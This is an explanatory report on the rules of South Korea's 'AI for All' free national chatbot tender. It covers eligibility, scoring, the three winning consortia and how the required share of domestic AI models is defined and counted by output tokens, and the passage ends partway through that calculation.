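# Tender rules for South Korea's free citizen AI chatbot program

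## The program and the documents that set its rules

AI for All (모두의 AI) is a South Korean government program that aims to give the whole population a free AI chatbot without usage limits, together with a software agent that finds public services and helps people apply for them. The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) owns the program and invited bids from companies on 13 July 2026. The National IT Industry Promotion Agency (NIPA), a public agency under the ministry, runs the tender and manages the agreements with the winners. The state picks two or three companies or groups of companies, lends them computing chips and sets conditions. The companies build and run the services, and the state does not build the AI inside them. SK Telecom, Kakao and KT lead the three groups that won in August, and the full launch is due on 15 December 2026.

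The program goes by several names. The tender's formal title means roughly "support for the universal use of AI services by all the people", according to a report from the ministry's briefing for bidders (김세현, 2026, *'모두의 AI' 본격 시동···"전 국민 '1인 1에이전트' 시대 만들 것"*). English-language coverage often calls it "AI for Everyone". It may get another name, since MSIT ran an open contest for a brand name and slogan from 26 October to 6 November (김동원, 2026, *'모두의 AI' 이름 국민이 짓는다…과기정통부, 공모전 개최*).

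Accounts of the announcement also differ on who may use the service. MLex's *South Korea unveils plan for free, unlimited homegrown AI chatbot service* (2026), a summary of the ministry's statement, uses the phrase "all citizens". Koh (2026), in *Public service 'AI for Everyone' set for launch within this year* on the government's own English-language site, wrote that anyone in the country could use it. Korean officials spoke of 국민, a word that strictly means nationals but in everyday use often means the public. The difference matters mainly to foreign residents, and the July announcements don't make clear whether they may use the service.

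### Models, chatbots, agents and chips

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, fitted to text and other data, that turns a request into an answer. A chatbot is the product built around the model, including the app or website and features such as search. One chatbot can use several models, sending easy questions to one and hard questions to another, so a rule can require a given percentage of a service to run on Korean models.

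An agent carries out tasks as well as answering questions. The tender's public-service agent should notice when a user qualifies for a benefit, check the conditions and help with the application. Each bidder also had to propose a specialized agent in an area where the bidder was strong, such as health or shopping.

Models generate text in tokens, which are each about the size of a word or part of one. Officials were considering using the tokens a model generates, called output tokens, to measure model shares. If a service generated 100 tokens and Korean models generated 60 of them, the Korean share would be 60%.

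AI for All runs on B200 AI chips, made by the American company Nvidia. Developers use AI chips to train a model, and operators use them to run the finished model each time someone asks it something, which engineers call inference. AI for All mostly needs chips for inference. At the briefing for bidders on 21 July, an MSIT official, Lee Jong-geun, defended the supply of up to 512 chips by saying that the winners would be building services on existing models, which takes fewer chips than developing new ones. 안 (2026), in *전국민 제공 '모두의 AI' 9월 베타·12월 서비스⋯"10여개社 경쟁할 듯" [일문일답]*, published the exchange.

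The models come largely from a separate government contest, the Independent AI Foundation Model project, in which Korean companies develop large models from scratch. AI for All uses that project's standard of independence, and a "domestic model" here means a Korean model that meets it. Few companies combine a good model, a popular app and experience with public services, and many therefore bid as a consortium, a group led by one company.

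### Why the government wanted it

The idea is older than the tender. According to 김돈정 (2026), in *AI 관련 정부지원사업 동향*, a survey of government AI schemes, the 123 national tasks that President Lee Jae-myung's government issued in September 2025 already included laying the groundwork for "AI for All". The national AI action plan of February 2026, the 국가인공지능전략위원회's *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), includes among its 12 strategy areas an "AI basic society", in which people can use AI whatever their income, age or digital skill. Haggard (2026), in *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI*, writes that Lee set the plans in motion at a summit in San Francisco in July 2026, but given these earlier documents, that can only be true of the international launch.

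On the day the tender opened, Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister and a deputy prime minister, presented the program at the National Fiscal Strategy Meeting, which the president chaired. Bae said people should learn AI and use it as freely as the Korean alphabet and arithmetic, according to 정 (2026), in *[국가재정전략회의]연내 무료 국산 AI 챗봇 나온다…'모두의 AI' 사업 착수*. The government gives two official reasons for the program.

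One is dependence on foreign services. The Next Web's *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access* (2026) reports figures from the bidding documents. About 23 million people, 44.5% of the population, use generative AI regularly, and most of them rely on foreign products. In April 2026 ChatGPT had 23.45 million Korean users, Gemini 8.45 million and Claude 2.41 million. ChatGPT's figure alone is slightly higher than the total for regular users of any generative AI, so the 44.5% probably comes from a survey about habits and the product figures from a count that also includes occasional users. The three product figures can't be added together, because many people use more than one. The ranking is still clear, and all three companies are American.

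Gong Jin-ho, who heads MSIT's AI policy planning division, said at the briefing that the United States and China treat AI as a strategic asset, and that a country that relies too heavily on their services could face restrictions or price rises, as 김세현 reported. Koh added that foreign companies already strictly limit their free versions. How much is worth spending to guard against possible restrictions and price rises depends on how good the Korean substitute turns out to be.

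How exposed Koreans are to a price rise depends on how many of them pay for AI now. The Next Web put the number at 1.8 million. *AI Will Handle Public Complaints Too* (Kim and Han, 2026) gave about 2 million paying subscribers out of about 23 million users, and described the other 21 million, all on free versions, as the program's main target. Both figures count people who currently pay for an AI service, and they agree once rounded, at 3 or 4% of the population, or 8 or 9% of users. A quarter of the population would be some 13 million subscribers, which is impossible if 21 million of the 23 million users pay nothing. A share that high would have to count a broader group, such as everyone who has ever bought an AI feature.

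The other official reason is unequal access. A government survey found that 31.9% of people in digitally vulnerable groups, including older people and those on low incomes, had ever used an AI service, compared with 59.4% of the general public, according to *South Korea launches free AI agent project for all citizens* (2026), an Asia Today report carried by Mahoning Matters. The bidding documents put the national figure somewhat higher, at about two-thirds. Bae linked the gap to a broader fear that AI will raise productivity while eliminating jobs and concentrating wealth, and promised that the program "will create equal opportunities for everyone".

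The remedy fits this problem less well. ChatGPT and Gemini already have free versions, so price alone can't explain why two-thirds of the vulnerable group have never tried AI. Removing usage limits mainly helps people who use AI enough to run into them. The public-service agent is more likely to reach people who have never tried AI, if anything in the program does, because it is supposed to approach people about benefits they haven't asked for.

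A third motive, industrial policy, explains features of the tender that the first two don't. The government is creating demand for Korean models, when it could have provided access by buying subscriptions to the best foreign product. 장 (2026), in *"해외 정부와 다르다"…AI G3 노린 韓, 전국민 무료 AI 내세운 까닭은*, describes the design as a way to give those models large-scale real-world use, which Korean developers have lacked. The Next Web called the domestic-model rule "a sovereign AI play disguised as a public service". "Disguised" seems unfair, since officials openly say they want to strengthen the domestic industry.

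Lee Seung-hyun, a former official of the presidential committee on digital government who now works for the Korean AI company Liner, told 장 that the mixed design was clever because some foreign models can support quality at the start while Korea builds up usage data and experience running the service. Some in the industry feared that AI for All and the Independent AI Foundation Model project would compete for the same chips and money. The usual answer is that the foundation model project develops models and AI for All turns them into products, though 장 points out that this works only if lessons from the service reach the model developers. Another industry source thought it more realistic to put Korean models into the portals and apps people already use than to persuade the whole population to adopt a new service. Some also worried that a free national service would undercut private companies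 that sell AI subscriptions.

### Whether any other country does this

According to The Next Web, South Korea would be the first G20 country to treat AI as a public service for everyone. Haggard makes a stronger claim in an article for the Korea Economic Institute of America, writing that "no other country has attempted anything close".

장 compared actual schemes and came to a more careful verdict, that such programs are rare:

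- Britain's GOV.UK Chat answers questions about benefits, pensions, housing and training from official information. It is open to the public but is not a general-purpose chatbot.
- Singapore's Pair is general-purpose, but it is for civil servants.
- India's IndiaAI Mission has secured more than 18,000 AI chips or similar units and supplies them to startups and researchers at up to 40% below the usual cost. It subsidizes developers and leaves the public to the market.
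- The United States concentrates on AI inside federal agencies, and China on government services and on companies' access to computing power and models.

None of these matches the Korean combination of a free, unlimited, general-purpose chatbot for everyone, with state backing for both development and operation. But Singapore is not in the G20, so the comparison covers only four of the other 18 member countries, which leaves "first in the G20" plausible but far from proven. The claim also depends on that full combination, since anyone with an internet connection in most G20 countries can already use some chatbot for free. South Korea has so far only promised the service to its whole population, with the launch planned for December.

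### Which texts carry the rules

A bidder in July 2026 had four sources for the rules, and they did not carry equal weight.

The public notice of 13 July opened the tender, and the call guide (공모안내서) sets out the detailed conditions. Companies accepted both documents by applying, and they are the texts to check a bid against. Both could still change after the tender opened. 김미정 (2026) reported in *정부, '모두의 AI' 공모 일주일 연장…연내 출시는 유지* that the deadline moved from 11 to 18 August after some rules on personal data changed.

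The ministry's press release of the same day, a summary for the public, is reliable on the outline (two or three companies, a free chatbot, an agent, a launch within the year) but a poor guide to the conditions. The best example is the domestic-model rule. Early coverage led with the requirement that at least 50% of the service run on domestic models. Under the call guide, the minimum for Korean models of all kinds is 80%, a higher share earns a higher score, and foreign models may do only what Korean ones cannot, according to 박 (2026), in *'모두의 AI' 국산 모델이 원칙·외산은 필요 최소로…10개 컨소 참여 전망*. The announced dates were even less reliable. The ministry promised a beta, or public trial version, in late September, but by early September Han and Shin (2026), in *Government to Invest 250 Billion Won in 'AI for All' Next Year*, were reporting one in October.

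Officials also answered questions at the briefing on 21 July. Lee Jong-geun spoke for MSIT, and Lee Myeong-seong and Kim Myeong-seon spoke for the NIPA team in charge of the tender. Some of their answers only explained the written rules. Lee Jong-geun said a company with no model of its own could apply, because the 50% condition doesn't mention a bidder's *own* model. The officials also said a company had to offer a separate service, which could link to existing ones, rather than add a few features to an existing app and call that AI for All.

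The officials said that other answers were provisional. Counting model shares by output tokens was an option under review. Lee Myeon-seong thought that one company might join two consortia if their services differed, but what would happen if both won still needed internal review and would be announced later. Lee Jong-geun thought the winners should have some freedom to use the lent chips to improve their services as well as run them, within limits that the ministry had yet to set. Lee said only that the idea of dropping a service with very few users and choosing a new company deserved thought. An auditor can't hold a company to remarks like these unless MSIT or NIPA later puts them in writing.

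Each winner signs an agreement that makes its proposal binding. The July plan scheduled the signing for early September, after the evaluation and a review of costs. 장 noted that government support for chips and running costs from 2027 depended on talks with other ministries and the National Assembly, so no July document could guarantee it. Companies were therefore bidding for a program that runs through 2030 with firm terms for only the first few months.

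The main rules as they stood during the tender were these:

| Matter | Rule | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Winners | Two or three companies or consortia | 장 |
| Models | At least 50% domestic models; at least 30% Korean models from other companies; foreign models only where necessary | 안, 박 |
| Products | A general chatbot, a public-service agent and a specialized agent | 안 |
| Price | Essential functions free and unlimited; charges or advertising allowed on extras | 안 |
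| State support | Up to 512 B200 chips in 2026, with a matching contribution from the companies | 장 |
| Bids | Due by 18 August, a week later than first announced | 김미정 |
| Launch | Beta in September, full service in December | 안 |

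## Who could bid and how the winners were chosen

Companies originally had 29 days to bid for AI for All, from 13 July until 5 p.m. on 11 August. NIPA would then check the documents, hold a written evaluation and a presentation, review the costs and sign agreements with the winners. The deadline was extended by a week, but the launch date stayed the same, 김 reported, so there was less time to judge the bids and build the services.

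| Step | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tender opens | 13 July |
| Briefing for bidders | 21 July |
| Bids close | 18 August, 5 p.m. |
| Bidders learn the result of the written evaluation | 21 August |
| Presentations | 27 August |
| MSIT announces the winners | 28 August |
| Agreements, after a review of costs | Planned for September |

The whole contest took ten days from the closing of bids to the announcement.

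### Who was eligible

MSIT wanted private companies with experience serving the public directly, according to Mahoning Matters. This seems to have been more a preference than a requirement, since MKD, a young company that sells an AI platform for office work to other businesses, reached the written evaluation.

A company could bid alone or lead a consortium. It didn't need its own AI model, and as 박 (2026) pointed out in *모두의 AI, 통신·AI·클라우드·플랫폼 참전한다…탐색전 치열*, it didn't need a model developer in its consortium either. Many bidders looked first for partners whose services would appeal to large numbers of people. Companies that had failed in the Independent AI Foundation Model project could also bid. Kakao and KT had both missed the main round of that contest, and 박 described them as staking everything on AI for All.

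According to 안, Kim Myeong-seon of NIPA said at the briefing that consortiums faced no limits on including public bodies or "demand institutions", the organizations that would use the AI. Kim explained that the priority was getting a full service to the whole population by the end of December. EBS, the public educational broadcaster, joined KT's bid, Seoul National University Hospital joined Kakao's, and the Korea Productivity Center joined one led by the software company ESTsoft.

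It is unclear whether one company could join two consortia, but this seems not to have mattered, since no company named as a member in press reports appears in more than one bid. The closest case is the Shinhan financial group, whose card company joined SK Telecom's consortium and whose bank joined Kakao's, both of which won.

Asked at the briefing whether a Korean AI-chip maker would improve a consortium's chances, Kim said that the tender notice mentioned only the chips the government would lend, but that a Korean chip maker could earn credit for contributing to the domestic AI industry. Many of these companies are startups, which Kim thought might bring extra points under the same heading. Kakao recruited the chip designer FuriosaAI, and KT recruited its rival Rebellions. The credit seems slightly at odds with the program's lending of Nvidia chips to the winners, and Kim didn't specify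 how much of a service would have to run on Korean chips to earn it.

### Ten expected bids became six

Lee Jong-geun of MSIT told the briefing to expect about ten bids, possibly more. Lee said most of the technology and platform companies that officials had met were very interested.

On the day the tender opened, Kakao had already committed to taking part, and the mobile operator LG Uplus planned to bid with LG AI Research, the LG group's model developer. SK Telecom, KT and Naver Cloud wanted to study the documents first, according to 서 (2026) in *이통3사·네카오, 정부 '모두의 AI' 참여 채비*. By 9 August all five, along with ESTsoft, were looking for partners as prospective lead companies, according to 박, but only ESTsoft's consortium had taken shape. The others would have had two days left under the original deadline, so the extension probably helped bidders more than its official reason, a change to rules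 on personal data, suggests.

Two of those six companies never led a bid. Naver Cloud, whose parent runs South Korea's biggest search portal, stayed out, as did Konan Technology, an AI software company that the press had also named as a likely candidate. Both preferred to build on their existing business and public-sector customers, according to *'모두의 AI' 공모 마감…네이버·코난 불참 속 통신 3사·AI 기업 총출동* (이, 2026). LG Uplus joined Kakao's consortium instead of competing with it. *이통3사·카카오 '모두의 AI' 출사표⋯네이버는 불참* (서, 2026), published just after bids closed, still listed LG Uplus as the leader of its own consortium. About two hours later, *모두의 AI, 6개 컨소시엄 출사표…SKT·카카오·KT 맞대결* (남, 2026) published MSIT's list of bidders, which included LG Uplus among Kakao's partners.

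The six bidders were SK Telecom, Kakao, KT, ESTsoft, Genon and MKD. Genon and MKD bid alone, although some reports, including *6곳 경쟁한 '모두의 AI'…SKT·카카오·KT 최종 선정* (오, 2026), describe all six bidders as consortia.

The tender drew six bids instead of the expected ten, but about 60 organizations took part, counting the six lead companies and the 56 partners in the four consortia. Some of the missing bids had merged into others, as LG's did. Naver's absence was a more serious loss because it was one of the few Korean companies that could have matched Kakao's reach.

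The three bidders that went on to lose had quite different cases to make, which 남 (2026), in *풀스택부터 대규모 연합까지…'모두의 AI' 6개 진영 강점과 전략은*, set out:

- ESTsoft makes the ALTools utilities and the ALYac antivirus program, and offered long experience of running software for ordinary users. Its partners included the cloud company Megazone, Wisenut and Polaris Office.
- Genon already had a public portal for AI services, Xena, which it had designed with the aims of AI for All in mind and had run since May 2026. It argued that it could convert Xena quickly.
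- MKD offered Keural, a platform that answers questions from an organization's internal data, sorts documents and carries out office tasks. Its chief executive, Kim Min-geun, thought a product already proven with businesses was close to what the program wanted.

### What each stage examined

Officials showed the scoring criteria at the July briefing, so bidders knew the weights four weeks before the final deadline. 서, 안 and 최 (2026), in *[단독] '모두의 AI' 5개사 서류평가 통과…SKT·KT·카카오·이스트소프트·제논*, gave the points:

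| Stage | Item | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Written | Competitiveness of the AI models and the service | 40 |
| Written | Use of the AI chips and plan for running the infrastructure | 30 |
| Written | Plan for developing the service | 30 |
| Presentation | Convenience of the service, and strategy for winning and keeping users | 50 |
| Presentation | Quality and stability of the service | 30 |
| Presentation | Contribution to the AI ecosystem | 20 |
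| Presentation | Bonus for the scale of corporate "matching" | Up to 3 |

"Matching" here most likely means what the companies themselves put in alongside the government's chips.

The written stage used points but worked as a pass-or-fail test, as 이데일리's *'모두의 AI' 공모에 SKT·카카오·KT 등 6개 사업자 출사표* (2026) noted in advance. An MSIT official told 서 and colleagues that the evaluators had judged bids fit or unfit, mainly on technical grounds. Bidders got their results on 21 August, three days after applications closed. MKD failed and the other five passed.

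A pass-or-fail written stage suggests that its points didn't count toward the final ranking. If so, the models had to be good enough to get through, but a much better model gave a bidder little direct advantage. The finalists then competed mainly on whether people would find the service easy to use, start using it and stay. This fits Lee Jong-geun's comments at the briefing that the quality users experience matters more than technical benchmarks when judging performance, and that user numbers may be the final measure. 전자신문's *모두의 AI, SKT·KT·EST 도전…서비스가 당락 가른다* (2026) had predicted in its headline that the service would decide who won.

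These weights also favored companies that already had millions of customers. A startup can design a convenient chatbot, but a messaging company or mobile operator can find users far more easily. The result is therefore weak evidence about which bidder had the best AI, though favoring large companies wasn't unfair, since the program has to reach the whole population within months.

박 reported extra credit for a higher share of Korean models, but none of the scoring items mentions that share by name, so it is unclear where the credit counted. It may have counted toward the competitiveness of the models, where the pass-or-fail format would have removed most of the advantage. Bidders would have had a much stronger incentive to exceed the minimum if it counted toward contribution to the AI ecosystem, which carried a fifth of the ordinary points at the presentation.

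Reports also differ on what the 30 points for quality covered. 서 and colleagues list the item as quality and *stability* (안정성), while reports of the ministry's announcement on 28 August, such as 안 (2026), in *'모두의 AI'에 SKT·카카오·KT 선정…연내 전국민 대상 출시 [상보]*, list it as quality and *safety* (안전성). The Korean words differ by a single letter, so one version may be a mistake. The meanings still differ considerably, since stability is about staying up when millions of people use the service and safety is about avoiding harmful answers. An auditor would need to check the wording in the call guide.

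### The presentations

The five remaining bidders presented on 27 August at NIPA's offices in Songpa, in southeastern Seoul. Each had 25 minutes to present and another 25 to answer the evaluators' questions, according to 안 and 서 (2026), in *'모두의 AI' 발표평가 종료⋯이르면 28일 최종 사업자 공개 [현장]*. Kakao and ESTsoft presented first, followed by KT, SK Telecom and Genon. Lead companies brought partners, and Kim Sung-hoon, head of the model developer Upstage, came with KT.

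The presentations included a video of a prototype, which let bidders show a planned service even though most had been assembling their consortia only weeks earlier. But a video can't show how a service performs under heavy use or answers questions its makers didn't choose. The evaluators were therefore mostly judging plans when they assessed stability or safety, whichever the item covered.

### Why the number of winners was open

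Lee Jong-geun said at the briefing that the government would not fix in advance whether the public would have two or three services to choose from at the end of the year. It would choose two companies if the evaluation showed that two could do the job well, or three if that seemed appropriate.

Because the ministry could choose either two or three winners, it didn't have to accept a weak third bid. But bidders couldn't be sure how many of the 512 lent chips they would get if they won, since a third winner would leave fewer for some of the others. For the public, a third service meant more choice and some protection if one failed. Lee didn't describe a minimum score or any other test for deciding between two and three, so the choice depended on the ministry's judgment once it had seen the bids.

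### The winners and their partners

MSIT announced on the morning of 28 August, the day after the presentations, that it had chosen SK Telecom, Kakao and KT. ESTsoft and Genon lost at this final stage. The ministry listed the winners in Korean alphabetical order, so the order doesn't show how they ranked.

The partner counts below come from MSIT's list of bidders. The names come from that list, from 서 (2026), in *'모두의 AI' SKT·KT·카카오 등 6곳 출사표⋯이달 말 사업자 선정(종합)*, and from 안 and 정 (2026), in *'모두의 AI' 본게임 시작…SKT·KT·카카오, 생활형 AI로 승부수 [종합]*.

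| Lead company | Partners | Main models and their developers | Other main partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 19 | Its own A.X K2, with other Korean models | Liner (AI search), Elice Group, Nota, SK Broadband, Shinhan Card, Hana Card, Goodoc (health), TMAP Mobility |
| Kakao | 14 | Its own Kanana; EXAONE from LG AI Research | LG Uplus, LG CNS, LG Electronics, Shinhan Bank, Seoul National University Hospital, Lunit (medical AI), FuriosaAI |
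| KT | 16 | Its own Mi:dm; models from Upstage, Motif Technologies, NC AI and Saltlux | Daum (web portal), Rebellions, Lablup, Musinsa (fashion), Zigbang (property), BC Card, EBS |

SK Telecom built its group around its own model and companies from the K-AI Alliance, which is made up of AI firms linked to the SK group. Kakao's bid was largely an alliance with LG. KT gathered the widest range of model developers, and 전자신문 expected this to give it an advantage on models. That range could also slow KT down, since its group would have to make all those models work together. 남 reported industry concern that combining several Korean models would be a considerable burden for any winner.

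Other counts of the partners are slightly higher. SK Telecom counts 20 participating companies, and *KT컨소시엄 17개사 한자리에⋯'모두의 AI' 12월 출시 준비 속도* (안, 2026) reports that 17 companies attended an October meeting of KT's consortium. KT's figure includes KT itself, and SK Telecom's probably includes SK Telecom. SK Telecom also advertises a total of 31 companies and institutions, but 11 of them have only a separate memorandum of understanding with SK Telecom and are not consortium members.

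The three winning groups overlap heavily with the participants in another government contest, the Independent AI Foundation Model project. SK Telecom, Upstage, LG AI Research and Motif reached that contest's second evaluation, and MSIT announced the result on 18 August, the day bids for AI for All closed. The first three companies passed, and each is in a different winning consortium. Motif was eliminated but had joined KT's bid, as 김 (2026) reported in *독파모 탈락 모티프, KT와 '모두의 AI' 재도전*. All four were therefore in winning bids, and no losing bid included any of them. The rules didn't require bidders to include a leading model developer, but every winner had one. It is hard to tell whether this helped them win, because they also had by far the largest customer bases.

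### What an outsider can't check

MSIT published neither the scores nor the ranking. It said the participating companies had asked it not to publish them, 안 reported. After the presentations, a representative of a partner company had jokingly asked reporters to find out who would come first.

The evening before, on 27 August, the ministry had published the full scores from the second evaluation in its other contest, the Independent AI Foundation Model project, without having announced that it would. *모티프의 독파모 평가 이의 제기는 타당한가* (이승현, 2026), a column about Motif's objection to the evaluation, gives the scores as 70.6 points for SK Telecom, 69.9 for Upstage, 69.0 for LG AI Research and 65.8 for Motif. The public could therefore see how far Motif had fallen short, but it has no way to tell how close ESTsoft and Genon came.

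Companies bidding for AI for All could earn up to three bonus points for their own contribution. In the foundation model contest, 1.6 points separated first place from third, and 3.2 separated third from fourth. That contest used different criteria, so its gaps are only a rough guide. But if the AI for All scores were as close, the bonus could have changed the order at the top and perhaps come close to deciding who got the last available place.

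Outsiders cannot tell whether a higher share of Korean models earned more points, or whether FuriosaAI and Rebellions brought their consortia the credit that Kim Myeong-seon had described. The ministry's decision to choose three winners is equally hard to assess. It would be easy to justify if three strong bids were well ahead of the rest, but if the third bid barely beat the fourth, it would be unclear why the ministry stopped at three.

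The bidders had an understandable interest in keeping the scores secret, since a low score could embarrass a company just as it was trying to attract users. But the public has a stronger interest than usual in the ranking, because first place was supposed to bring twice as many chips as second or third. If MSIT or a winner discloses how many chips each consortium received, the largest allocation will probably reveal which one placed first, unless the review of costs and of each company's needs changed the planned split.

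## The domestic-model requirement and how to count it

Each AI for All service has to run mainly on Korean models. 안 reported these conditions from the July briefing:

- At least 50% of the service must use domestic models, meaning those that meet the independence standard.
- At least 30% must use Korean models that other companies developed. This condition is meant to keep several Korean developers in business.
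- Foreign models may handle only functions that are hard to build with Korean ones, such as difficult reasoning or multimodal work, which involves images, sound or video as well as text.

The 30% condition also limits how much a bidder can use its own model. Other Korean companies, including direct competitors, must supply at least 30% of the service, so the bidder's own model can supply at most 70%, and less if the service also uses foreign models. This limit applies even to the company with the best model in Korea.

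The call guide allows bidders to use foreign models only to the "minimum necessary" extent, 박 reported. A service with 15% foreign use could therefore meet both percentage minimums and still break the rules if a Korean model could have done that work.

Reports differ on how strict this test is. 안 wrote that foreign models may do what is *difficult* to build with Korean ones, while 박 wrote that they may do only what Korean ones *cannot* replace. Suppose a Korean model solves 70 out of 100 hard mathematics problems and a foreign model solves 90. A company would have a fair argument for using the foreign model under 안's wording, but probably not under 박's, since the Korean model can do the job, only less well.

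### Whether 50% and 30% add up to 80%

The 80% minimum that 박 reported from the call guide is the sum of 50% and 30%, which suggests that the two shares don't overlap and a bidder must meet both.

At the same briefing, however, Lee Jong-geun of MSIT said a company without its own model could use other companies' models for at least 50% of its service, and would then "naturally" meet the 30% condition as well. This is true only if the same usage can count toward both shares. If the shares were separate, a company that used other developers' models for exactly 50% of its service would still need another 30%.

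Some invented bidders show where the two readings differ, assuming that all their Korean models meet the independence standard:

| Bidder | Own model | Other Korean models | Foreign models | If the shares can overlap | If they add up to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 30% | 15% | Passes | Passes |
| B | 70% | 15% | 15% | Fails | Fails |
| C | 30% | 30% | 40% | Passes | Fails |
| D | 0% | 60% | 40% | Passes | Fails |
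| E | 0% | 80% | 20% | Passes | Passes |

Bidder B fails on both readings because it relies too much on its own model, even though 85% of its service is Korean. Bidder D is the kind of company Lee was describing. Like Bidder C, it uses Korean models for 60% of its service, which is enough only if the shares can overlap.

The 80% figure is more likely to be binding. 박 attributes it to the call guide, which bidders accepted by applying. Lee was answering a question about whether companies without a model could bid, and may have left out a further condition. However, 박 may have added two numbers that the ministry never meant to add. The exact wording of the call guide would settle this. Bidders could satisfy either reading by planning for at least 80% Korean models, with at least 30% from other companies.

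Nam (2026), in *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions*, describes the two shares in yet another way, applying the 50% to "the AI models used for the service" and the 30% to the service's "AI model usage". Taken literally, the 50% is a share of the number of models, while the 30% is a share of the work they do. A service with one Korean model from another company and one foreign model would then comply even if the foreign model did 70% of the work. The wording is probably loose, since Lee talked about measuring how much each model is used.

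Counting models would be a poor test because it doesn't measure how much each model is used. *'삼성SDS 5종·네이버클라우드 6종'⋯정부 '공무원용 AI' LLM 모델 살펴보니* (서, 2026) published a list, which MSIT had given to a lawmaker's office, of the models on a separate government AI platform for civil servants. Four of the 11 entries (36%) are Korean, but those four could receive most of the civil servants' requests or almost none.

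Different models may qualify under the two conditions. Both 안 and Nam mention the independence standard in connection with the 50%, but neither repeats it for the 30%. A Korean company's adaptation of a foreign model might therefore count toward the 30% but not the 50%. A service could then count as 80% Korean even if more than a third of that share was built on foreign technology.

### What makes a model domestic

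The independence standard's core requirement is that a developer build its model "from scratch". Asia Business Daily's *One More Elite Team to Be Recruited for 'Independent AI Foundation Model'* explains this as designing the whole model from the ground up instead of modifying someone else's.

A developer building a model from scratch starts with random numbers and adjusts them through months of training on text and other data until the model gives useful answers. A much cheaper method is to download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the finished numbers, and train it a little further on Korean text. The result may write better Korean than the original, but most of its abilities come from the original developer's training. The civil servants' platform also lists adapted foreign models as foreign, and its seven foreign entries include two models based on Google's Gemma.

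Models that fall between these two methods are open to dispute. Developers everywhere use published designs and shared software, so a standard that banned all borrowing would exclude almost everyone. A company might also train the part of a model that handles language from scratch but take the part that interprets images from another developer. Whether the whole model is then independent depends on how much weight the evaluators give to each part.

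The Independent AI Foundation Model project ran into this problem in its first round. Two of the five teams, Naver Cloud and NC AI, lost their places in January 2026, though most observers had expected only one to go. Naver Cloud was eliminated because of a controversy over whether it had built its model from scratch. Asia Business Daily links the controversy only to Naver Cloud. People in the industry then argued about what the criteria meant and how evaluators should apply them.

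MSIT responded by looking for a replacement team and planning a stronger originality criterion. DigitalToday reported that the ministry narrowly chose Motif Technologies over Trillion Labs. Evaluators praised Motif for designing many core parts of its models itself. The ministry was also considering splitting the assessment of proprietary technology into more detailed items.

The second evaluation, in August, included stronger checks on independence, according to Money Today (2026). One category rose from 10 to 15 points, though the newspaper doesn't make clear whether the extra points were for independence, usability or both. The competing teams agreed on the criteria among themselves, which probably reduced complaints but also means that the companies helped set the criteria they were judged on.

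AI for All borrows this standard for a different purpose. In the contest, experts score originality as part of their evaluation, and a model with a middling score can stay in. To calculate the domestic share of tokens, someone has to classify each model as either domestic or not.

### Why eliminated models can still count

At the briefing, a questioner asked about models whose developers had dropped out of the contest. Lee said a model could count as domestic if it currently met the independence standard, and that elimination didn't mean a model failed that standard.

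This makes sense because teams can lose for other reasons. 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]*, reported that Motif was eliminated in August after doing well on technical benchmarks and less well on usability. Those results don't cast doubt on where its model came from.

Naver Cloud is the difficult case because it lost its place over the same standard that the tender borrows. The model it entered presumably wouldn't count, unless the evaluators' objection was narrower than press reports suggest. A later Naver model might count, because Lee's answer depended on whether a model meets the standard now. Naver didn't bid, but the question would matter if a winner licensed one of its models, which it could do.

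It is also unclear who decides whether a model meets the standard. The Korean sentence in 안's transcript could mean either the company or an unnamed evaluator. If it means the company, bidders would certify their own models, which would be a weak safeguard given how long experts argued over Naver Cloud's model.

### The models that the winners named

*'모두의 AI' 본게임 시작…SKT·KT·카카오, 생활형 AI로 승부수 [종합]* (안 and 정, 2026) summarizes the winners' announcements, which name these models or their developers. The table adds some details from later reports and MSIT's list of bidders.

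| Winner | Its own model | Models from other companies | Record in the Independent AI Foundation Model project |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | Several Korean models, not named | SK Telecom passed the second evaluation |
| Kakao | Kanana | EXAONE, from LG AI Research | Kakao missed the main round; LG AI Research passed the second evaluation |
| KT | Mi:dm | Solar, from Upstage; models from Motif, NC AI and Saltlux | KT missed the main round; Upstage passed the second evaluation; Motif and NC AI went out |

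SK Telecom has the safest claim to the 50% because it is using A.X K2, which passed the contest's second evaluation, as Asia Business Daily's *Six Companies, Including SKT, KT, and Kakao* noted. It is weaker on the other condition, which requires Korean models from other companies for at least 30% of its service. It hasn't said which ones it will use, and none of the other three developers that reached the second evaluation is in its consortium. It could still use their models, since Lee said bidders could pay to use another company's model over the internet, run a published one themselves or negotiate access.

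Kakao and KT are in the opposite position. Both have strong outside models, so they should meet the 30% easily. But their own models, Kanana and Mi:dm, never went through the evaluations that tested A.X K2, EXAONE and Solar. They may well meet the standard, but someone has to check. If Kanana didn't qualify, Kakao would have to get half of its service from EXAONE and other qualifying models. KT has more alternatives, and 안 reported that Kim Sung-hoon, Upstage's chief executive, told partners in October that Solar would power a finished service for daily life and work.

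This assumes that a consortium partner counts as another company. If "other companies" meant companies outside the consortium, EXAONE wouldn't count toward Kakao's 30%, and KT would need models from companies other than its current model partners. That reading would make little sense in a program that encouraged joint bids, and nothing in Lee's answers supports it.

A good contest result also applies only to the model that took part, and developers often release several sizes under similar names. SK Telecom's previous generation, for example, included A.X K1, with 500 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and a light version with 7 billion, according to Nam. A busy chatbot will probably send many easy questions to small models because they are faster and cheaper. An auditor would therefore need to check the versions that answer users.

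The announcements give no percentages. Since a higher domestic share earned a better score, the winners may well have promised more than the minimum, and the agreements make their proposals binding. Each winner could therefore have its own required share, which isn't public.

### Counting by output tokens

Output tokens, the measure officials were considering, have two advantages. Companies already log how many each model generates. Developers also often charge by the token, so the count roughly tracks how much business a Korean developer gets, which suits a rule meant to create demand for Korean models.

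Answers vary greatly in length, which complicates the count. The tender reserves foreign models for the hardest work, which tends to produce the longest answers, so a few of their answers can make up a large share of the total output.

Suppose a Korean model's answers average 300 tokens and a foreign model's average 2,000. If a service sends 10 of every 100 questions to the foreign model, that model generates 20,000 tokens and the Korean model generates 27,000. The foreign model therefore produces 43% of the tokens while answering 10% of the questions.

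The general formula is:

foreign share = (f × F) ÷ (f × F + (1 − f) × K)

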